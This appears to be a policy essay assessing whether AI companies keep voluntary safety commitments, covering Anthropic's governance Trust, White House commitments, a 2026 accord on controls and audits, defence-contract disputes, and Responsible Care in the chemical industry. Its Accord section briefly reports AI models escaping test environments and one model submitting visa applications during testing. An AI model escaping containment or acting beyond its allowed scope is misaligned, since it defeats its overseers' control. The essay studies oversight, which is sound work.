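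Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom than most to accept such costs, because the company, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Its charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts think this leaves Anthropic wide leeway in deciding whether it is serving the public. The structure protects directors who choose safety over profit but gives them little reason to make that choice.

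The Trust is meant to supply directors who will constrain the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors, so management can't simply replace one who opposes it.

Turnover on the Trust has been high. Of the original five trustees, Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the research institute he ran. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job and joined OpenAI's board in 2026. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, listed only three trustees after those departures. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, whose background is in global health. Recent additions include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's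 supreme court, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026.

The Trust's power comes from special Class T shares, which pay nothing but carry the right to elect and remove certain directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust could at first choose one of five directors. This was to rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The shares also entitle the trustees to advance notice of certain major decisions.

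The trustees have used this right to choose the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the directors the Trust can elect will hold a majority of board seats after the share listing.

### No known effect on a release

The Trust is not publicly known to have delayed, restricted or stopped any model. Anthropic did not credit it with the decision to hold back Mythos Preview or with the delays announced in November. Trustees may have influenced these decisions privately, since the company briefs them regularly and they advise its leaders, but nobody has testified in court about any such influence, as Zico Kolter did about OpenAI's committee.

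The Trust's powers also make a visible intervention unlikely. It cannot ordinarily veto a release. Its right to approve certain Risk Reports applies only when Anthropic relies on the argument about competitors, and the company still rated the risk from its models as low in 2026. Otherwise, to get even three more weeks of testing, the Trust would have to take the slow and drastic step of replacing directors. The new directors could then overrule or dismiss Amodei.

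The trustees gained a more practical power in April 2026, when Anthropic let them demand an outside review of a Risk Report and gave them a say over who conducts it. They can demand a review without starting a fight over control of the company. A review would not delay a release by itself, but it could give the trustees evidence that didn't come from management.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Shareholders have always had some way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe in case the experimental arrangement went wrong. The Information reported that an unspecified supermajority could make such changes. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page on the partly automated reference site Longterm Wiki, one of two possible routes until November 2025 required 75% of a defined group of votes. Large investors could therefore have threatened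 the Trust if enough of them had agreed.

After the listing in November 2026, that threat came less from investors and more from the founders. According to Anthropic's amended filing, *S-1/A-2*, a company owned by the seven founders receives a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

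This arrangement protects the trustees well against outside investors, because a hedge fund that wants faster releases can't outvote the founders no matter how many shares it buys. It protects them least against the founders who run the company. In a dispute over a release, the trustees' most likely opponent is Amodei, who is a founder. His sister Daniela, who chairs the board, is also a founder.

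If the Trust's directors tried to block an important model and Amodei opposed them, employees would matter a great deal. At OpenAI in 2023, staff reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would also have formal votes. Many of them joined because of the company's reputation for safety, but they also own valuable shares, and it is hard to predict which consideration would prevail.

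The trustees' backgrounds may matter too. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke knows a lot about systemic risk, but he would depend on others to judge whether a sabotage test was any good. The trustees could hire their own experts or ask for outside reviews. If they rely mainly on Anthropic's briefings, they will tend to see each risk as the company's managers do.

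### Can a company bind itself with rules it can rewrite?

Anthropic published nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. Critics can fairly question whether the policy constrains Anthropic at all if the company can change any rule it finds inconvenient.

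The policy's defenders usually argue that changing a rule in public hurts the company. Anthropic publishes each new version, keeps the old ones online and usually marks the differences, so critics can show exactly what it has dropped. Amodei also argues that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that losing these recruits to Anthropic pushes other companies to copy the practice. If so, Anthropic should lose recruits when it abandons such a practice.

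The toy model can include this cost. Let C be what a company loses by openly rewriting a promise before it is due. A company that cares only about money now keeps the promise when

D < q × R and D < C

where D is the cost of keeping it, and q × R is the expected loss from breaking it. Suppose that breaking the promise would certainly come to light and cost $100 million, while rewriting it would cost $40 million in lost goodwill. The company accepts a six-week delay at $5 million a week, because $30 million is less than either figure. If the delay would take ten weeks and cost $50 million, the company rewrites the promise. A $100 million fine for breaking it would make no difference, because a company that changes its rule in time never breaks it.

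On this view, a rule that a company can rewrite constrains it only while following the rule would hurt the company less than rewriting it. Anthropic's record seems to fit this. It added the promised safeguards to Opus 4, which was fairly cheap, after trimming the part of the promise about insiders. It dropped its promise to pause, which could have been ruinously expensive, before anything had forced it to stop.

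The timing is a reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. A company that expects to hit a limit has good reason to reconsider it, and Anthropic's concern about acting alone may have been sincere. But its executives changed the policy when they could already see how the old rules might soon restrict the company, and setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent that.

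Rewriting the policy does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's business much. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. Customers probably care far more about Claude's quality than about a clause on pausing, and growth might have been even faster without the criticism. Some of the damage fell on other developers. If people conclude from Anthropic's example that safety promises are worthless, every developer earns less goodwill by making one, including those that would have kept their word.

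Anthropic could make its rules harder to change and still be able to correct mistakes. It could require the Trust's consent for any change that weakens a safeguard, instead of just consulting the Trust. It could also publish such changes some time before they take effect, which it doesn't have to do now. Even a month's notice would have prevented it from relaxing its security rules eight days before releasing Opus 4.

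## Promises made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic could rewrite its scaling policy because it had made the promise alone. A promise to a government looks harder to drop, since the government can ask whether it was kept. Leading developers have made two sets of safety promises to the White House, one to Joe Biden's administration in 2023 and one to Donald Trump's in 2026. Researchers have already scored the companies on the first set.

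### The eight commitments of 2023

The 2023 document ran to three pages. The companies promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking (a practice called red-teaming)
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and other companies
3. protect the weights of unreleased and proprietary models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy)
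4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties
5. develop ways for people to recognise sound and images made by AI
6. publish their models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and risks
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

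The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market. Read literally, it required almost nothing of a developer that stayed just behind the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' promises stayed in place.

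The White House set up no way to monitor the promises. Only the sixth obliged companies to tell the public anything.

### Scoring 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Wang, Huang and colleagues in October 2025, is the fullest assessment. Its method is similar to that of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which two of its four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the document's own wording. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

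OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The 16 scores listed in the published paper average 52.5%, although the paper gives the average as 54% in its summary and 53.3% in its results. Other versions give 52% or 53%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of three points each. One line of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because five companies with at most two points each could not bring the average for all 16 above 21%. Companies also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34%.

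### One indicator, worked through

The seventh commitment includes a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of a product. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection passed. Their documents described safety assessments before a launch and teams authorized to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed, though it missed only five indicators in all.

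The indicator is stricter than many of the others, but it still tests what a company has written about its team's power rather than how the team has used it. Google got the point without having to show that its staff had ever delayed a product. Three months after the study's cut-off date, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a company can have well-defined release procedures and still ignore its ethics staff. Such a company might well earn the point.

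### How far to trust the scores

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 11 zeros on security probably reflect this kind of secrecy, since some developers described their protections only when asked to for the transparency index. The eight zeros on bounties are stronger evidence that companies neglected the commitment, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has to tell them about the reward.

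In other cases the scoring was generous. Companies averaged 92% on making AI-generated sound and images recognisable, largely because the half that did not develop models producing either got full marks. Four of the 30 indicators belong to this commitment, so a company without such models could gain 13 percentage points. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37% overall, and 13 points would be more than a third of that score. But some companies that mostly don't develop models lost points for not protecting their weights.

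Vague promises are also easy to satisfy. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that encryption on Meta's platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. They could not have known that Meta's own child safety managers had objected to its chatbots during the period they studied, because the managers' messages became public only through a lawsuit. A score based on what companies choose to publish will almost inevitably miss such evidence.

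### The companies' own accounts

Half of the 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, published material about how they were meeting the commitments. After a year, MIT Technology Review journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing and publishing information and on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The later study had broadly similar findings.

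Some companies claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted this as public reporting, which is a separate commitment, and required more for information sharing. Other companies and governments can read what Meta publishes, but the information-sharing commitment covers dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards, which a responsible company would often want to disclose to a government without making them public.

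Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems, so it did not score the point. Anthropic was more helpful to outsiders because it published a page listing each of its commitments and what it has done about them, which at least lets critics dispute particular claims.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Even a perfect score would not show that a promise had constrained a company. All 16 companies published their models' abilities, for example, but they would almost certainly have done so anyway to sell the models.

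The scores suggest that many of the promises fitted what the leading companies already did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The two extra months can hardly explain this 24-point gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices matched the commitments better. If so, a high score may partly reflect how little a company had to change.

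The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, were the six highest scorers. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership may help companies keep their promises, since the association publishes technical guidance, but being a member also earned most of the six a point for sharing information about risks. Four of the six founded the association in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House that they would set up or join such a forum. The White House may have prompted them to create it, or they may have promised something they were about to do anyway.

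Separating these explanations would require scores from before the promises, and scores for similar companies that never signed. Suppose, in an invented example, that signatories rose from 35% to 54% while comparable companies outside the agreement rose from 30% to 45%. The effect of signing would then be

(54 − 35) − (45 − 30) = 4 percentage points

and the other 15 points of the signatories' improvement would have other causes, such as customers' demands or new technology. Even the four points would be uncertain. Companies that already plan to improve may be more likely to sign, which would make signing look more effective than it is. If companies outside the agreement copy those inside it, signing would look less effective.

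Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so they can't compare signatories with other companies or show how their conduct changed over time. Apple signed a year late and scored just 13%, which could mean that signing earlier led other companies to disclose more, but could equally reflect Apple's secrecy and the fact that it had only five months to publish anything. The researchers recommend that signatories report on each promise after about six months, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies changed.

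### The Seoul promises of 2024

A firm deadline can provide better evidence than a score that a promise changed a company's behavior. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already made promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

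The central promise was to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

At least ten of the 16 had published a framework by the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's dates from 2023, so the Seoul promise cannot have caused it. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. They might have written frameworks eventually, but the release of so many in one month suggests that the deadline at least sped them up.

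Anthropic kept the easier part of its Seoul promise, which was to publish a framework. It also promised unconditionally to hold back any model whose risks are intolerable, and its decision in February 2026 to drop its general duty to pause is hard to reconcile with that. Anthropic might answer that it has not yet had such a model, but making a similar promise at an international summit did not stop it from rewriting its policy.

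### The White House Accord of 2026

The second set of promises followed incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases by September 2026. On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

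Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg proposed the agreement at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both had signed in 2023. A company that helps write its own promise can make sure it is not too expensive to keep. It also knows which promises are practical.

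The Accord is a single page plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it says developers of frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including whether it breaks into systems it should not touch
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
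- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems

As Mascellino describes them, none of these layers includes the power to stop a release. The committee must ensure that the company deals with a fault, but a company could say it was doing so while still selling the model.

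The original text contained no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies and a government task force agreed to deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker promise about directors, saying they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

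The order is slightly odd, because a company can hire an auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and the auditor might not report until after several more models had come out.

### Compared with 2023

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord and December timetable |
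|---|---|---|
| Precision | Eight broad aims, some as vague as protecting children | A team, an auditor and a board committee, but no agreed level of safety |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Verification | No monitoring | An auditor whom the company hires, and its own directors |
| Public information | A promise to report abilities, limits and risks | A plan for technical controls, but no known duty to publish audits |
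| Penalty | None | None |

The Accord is more precise than the 2023 document about what a company must set up. An outsider will find it much easier to tell whether Meta has hired an auditor than whether it has "empowered" a safety team. But the Accord is hardly more precise about what these arrangements must achieve. The internal standards could be demanding or almost empty. The companies still have to work out common standards, and they agreed to meet regularly to do so.

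Wang and colleagues also recommended tailoring promises to what each company does. The Accord gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same duties as OpenAI. That may be harmless, but a check on how models behave in training will matter much less at Nvidia than at OpenAI.

In 2023 the companies promised to publish information but had nobody to check it. The 2026 Accord's biggest improvement, at least on paper, is to add outside auditors, which California's SB 53 does not require. The auditors can look at evidence that companies never publish, so they could learn how well a company protects its models instead of treating missing disclosures as failures. However, the public may learn very little from the audits, because the auditors report to the directors and the companies did not promise to publish the results.

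Much also depends on who the auditors are. Even METR, which takes no payment from developers, worried about losing access to them. An auditor that a company hires and can replace also risks losing its fees. The December timetable does not seem to define who qualifies as independent.

The Accord may change very little for some signatories. OpenAI already had internal reviewers and a board committee that can halt a release. It announced its embedded assessments seven weeks after signing, so the Accord may have encouraged them, but Sam Altman had promised outsiders more access before that. The Accord is more likely to change what Nvidia or SpaceX does, since neither is known for outside safety reviews. Researchers could test this by recording what each company had in place on 28 September 2026, the day before it signed. Nobody seems to have made such a record for the 2023 promises.

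### What happens to a company that does not comply

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it carries no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said companies understood that "they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

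Unlike in 2023, a government task force is now watching the signatories. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The task force took its first action in October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The FTC can also sue companies that deceive consumers, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise only to "aim" for a board meeting.

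In the toy model, the December deadlines raise q, the chance that outsiders notice a breach, because journalists can ask each company in January for its auditor's name. R, the loss from discovery, is harder to guess. An angry president can hurt a company in ways not written into any agreement, but Trump has also resisted calls for new AI rules and praised the industry's self-policing. D, the cost of keeping the promise, is small because companies of this size can easily afford an auditor. The companies will therefore probably meet most of the deadlines, but that will be weak evidence of whether the Accord can make them give up anything valuable.

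Congress could turn the Accord's commitments into law. The Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as leaving room for tougher federal rules. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". A conspicuous failure by one signatory would strengthen the case for a law, which gives the other five a reason to press that company to comply. But the prospect of a law is a weaker deterrent for a company tempted to cheat, because that company would keep all the profit from an early release, while the law would bind its competitors as well.

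Acting on an audit will be expensive for a company when the auditor finds, shortly before a launch, that its controls do not work. The Accord calls for the company to fix the controls but does not require it to delay the launch.

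## When a promise costs money: defence contracts, a postponed share listing and the chemical industry

The White House Accord has not yet cost its signatories much. Military work is a harder test of a company's promises because contract values often become public, so outsiders can estimate what a company loses by refusing a contract. Google and Anthropic have both promised to limit how armed forces use their AI. Google dropped its promise in less than seven years, while Anthropic has kept its promise and is still in court over the consequences.

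### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Thousands of employees signed a letter in spring 2018 asking the company to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later it published its AI Principles, which ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

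The protest almost certainly caused the pledge, but how much the pledge cost Google is less clear. Google's head of cloud computing told employees that Maven was worth only $9 million, while internal emails obtained by journalists suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also decided not to bid for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the necessary security certifications, and Amazon was the favourite, so Google probably gave up only a slim chance of winning. In 2022, with the pledge still in force, Google accepted a place on the replacement contract.

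Google deleted the pledge in February 2025, arguing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In terms of the toy model, keeping the promise now meant giving up more money, because defence work was becoming more attractive. In July the Defense Department gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Rewriting the promise had also become less risky, because Google's employees had less power to object than in 2018. The company had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

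### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser rules than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI rather than a person decides to attack.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law to account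 for what AI can do. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

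Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. Anthropic said that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. But private talks continued, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally applied the label, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

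### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a separate court, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. That eased fears that Anthropic would become "an industry pariah", according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

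Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

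The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, sided with the government by two votes to one on 25 September. It found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered.

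On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the request as unresolved in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed similar rulings before.

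The courts' disagreement matters to any company considering a similar promise. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for arguing in public, and a quieter company might have lost only the contract. If the appeals court is right, the limits themselves can justify excluding a supplier. Lin's account also complicates the toy model, because publicity usually makes a promise more reliable but here seems to have made it more expensive to keep.

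### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened far more. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Anthropic had reason to estimate high, since it needed to show the court serious harm, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. Even a $1 billion loss would be a thousand times the maximum fine for a violation of California's AI safety law.

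The actual loss seems to have been much smaller, largely because Lin suspended the measures within a month. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic tried to reassure customers by explaining that the label covered only the use of Claude directly in military contracts. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers and published in Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October the company still listed the dispute among the risks to investors.

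Some customers moved towards Anthropic. According to Booth, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after the break with the government. Anthropic's finances also held up, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. But Amodei refused before he knew that a judge would limit the damage.

Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and news of an OpenAI deal with the department came within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but there is no sign that either company turned down military work as a result. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have had more effect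 on which company supplied the department than on what the department could do.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI company will keep an expensive promise. Anthropic could have signed, as others did, and it risked billions by refusing. It is harder to tell whether the promise itself caused the refusal, since Amodei had long written about the dangers of both uses and might have refused because of his beliefs, even without a published rule. Nobody has credited the Long-Term Benefit Trust or another board with the decision. Anthropic was also in an unusually strong bargaining position. By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the label. A company whose product the government could easily do without would have found the same promise harder to keep.

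### OpenAI's postponed share listing

On 11 September 2026 Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He wanted to focus on what safety required and how the industry could work with governments. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a possible listing in June but had never announced a date.

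Altman's reason may be sincere. Public shareholders can sue over falling share prices and may press for quick growth, so a chief executive who expects to delay products might prefer to keep the company private. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks after the interview.

But a company with no interest in safety might have waited too. OpenAI would have had to sell shares weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while California's attorney general was investigating, and describe both the break-in and the investigation in a prospectus for which investors could hold it liable. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had just resigned, warning that AI developers believed their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Investors might have paid less for the shares then. OpenAI could also hope for a better price later because its business was growing quickly.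 Its finance chief had said that annualised revenue rose 20% from June to July.

Anthropic filed publicly for its own listing on 26 October, six weeks after Altman's interview, although it faced many of the same public fears. This suggests that general worry about AI did not force a company to wait. But OpenAI also had its own security failure to deal with, which gave it stronger safety and commercial reasons to wait, so the comparison with Anthropic doesn't settle which of the two led it to postpone.

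No promise, safety framework or board is known to have required OpenAI to postpone its listing. Altman said the company felt no pressure to list, which implies that it gave up little by waiting. Postponing a listing does not make a model safer unless the company uses its freedom from public shareholders to do something expensive.

### Responsible Care

Both AI cases lack a good comparison group. The chemical industry provides better evidence about voluntary promises, because American law has long required factories to report the toxic chemicals they release, whether or not their owners have promised anything.

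The main US trade association for chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for instance, but didn't specify by how much.

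One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the results. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each facility they then estimated how much pollution to expect, given its size, its branch of the industry and the year. In simplified form, its relative emissions were

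relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

and a facility improved if this number fell.

In an invented example, a plant releases 130 units when similar plants release 100, so it scores 30. A year later it releases 115 units, but similar plants are down to 80, and its score rises to 35. The plant could truthfully advertise a 12% cut in pollution, even though it has fallen further behind similar plants.

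The programme as a whole seems to have followed a similar pattern. The industry's toxicity-weighted pollution fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what King and Lenox expected of them. After 1990 the rest of the industry sped up, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Someone who looked only at members might have credited the programme with progress that other companies were making faster without it.

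King and Lenox also found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of the programme. These companies had the most to gain from a good reputation, and the programme did not exclude them. Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it among the main problems of such programmes, along with free riding and moral hazard (here, joining and then making little effort).

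The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company mainly with itself over time, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. That test is weak because it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members might also have reported their pollution more honestly, or the programme might have pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. The study's models explained little of the variation between companies.

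Two later studies had more mixed results. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They reported in 2013 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but cut its accidents by about 69%. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If AI is similar, voluntary programmes will probably do more to prevent model theft, which would hurt the developer directly, than to prevent harms to other people.

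The programme also changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender as saying it had replaced its old codes and added compulsory security rules with outside verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. King thinks effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and face a threat from regulators or campaigners.

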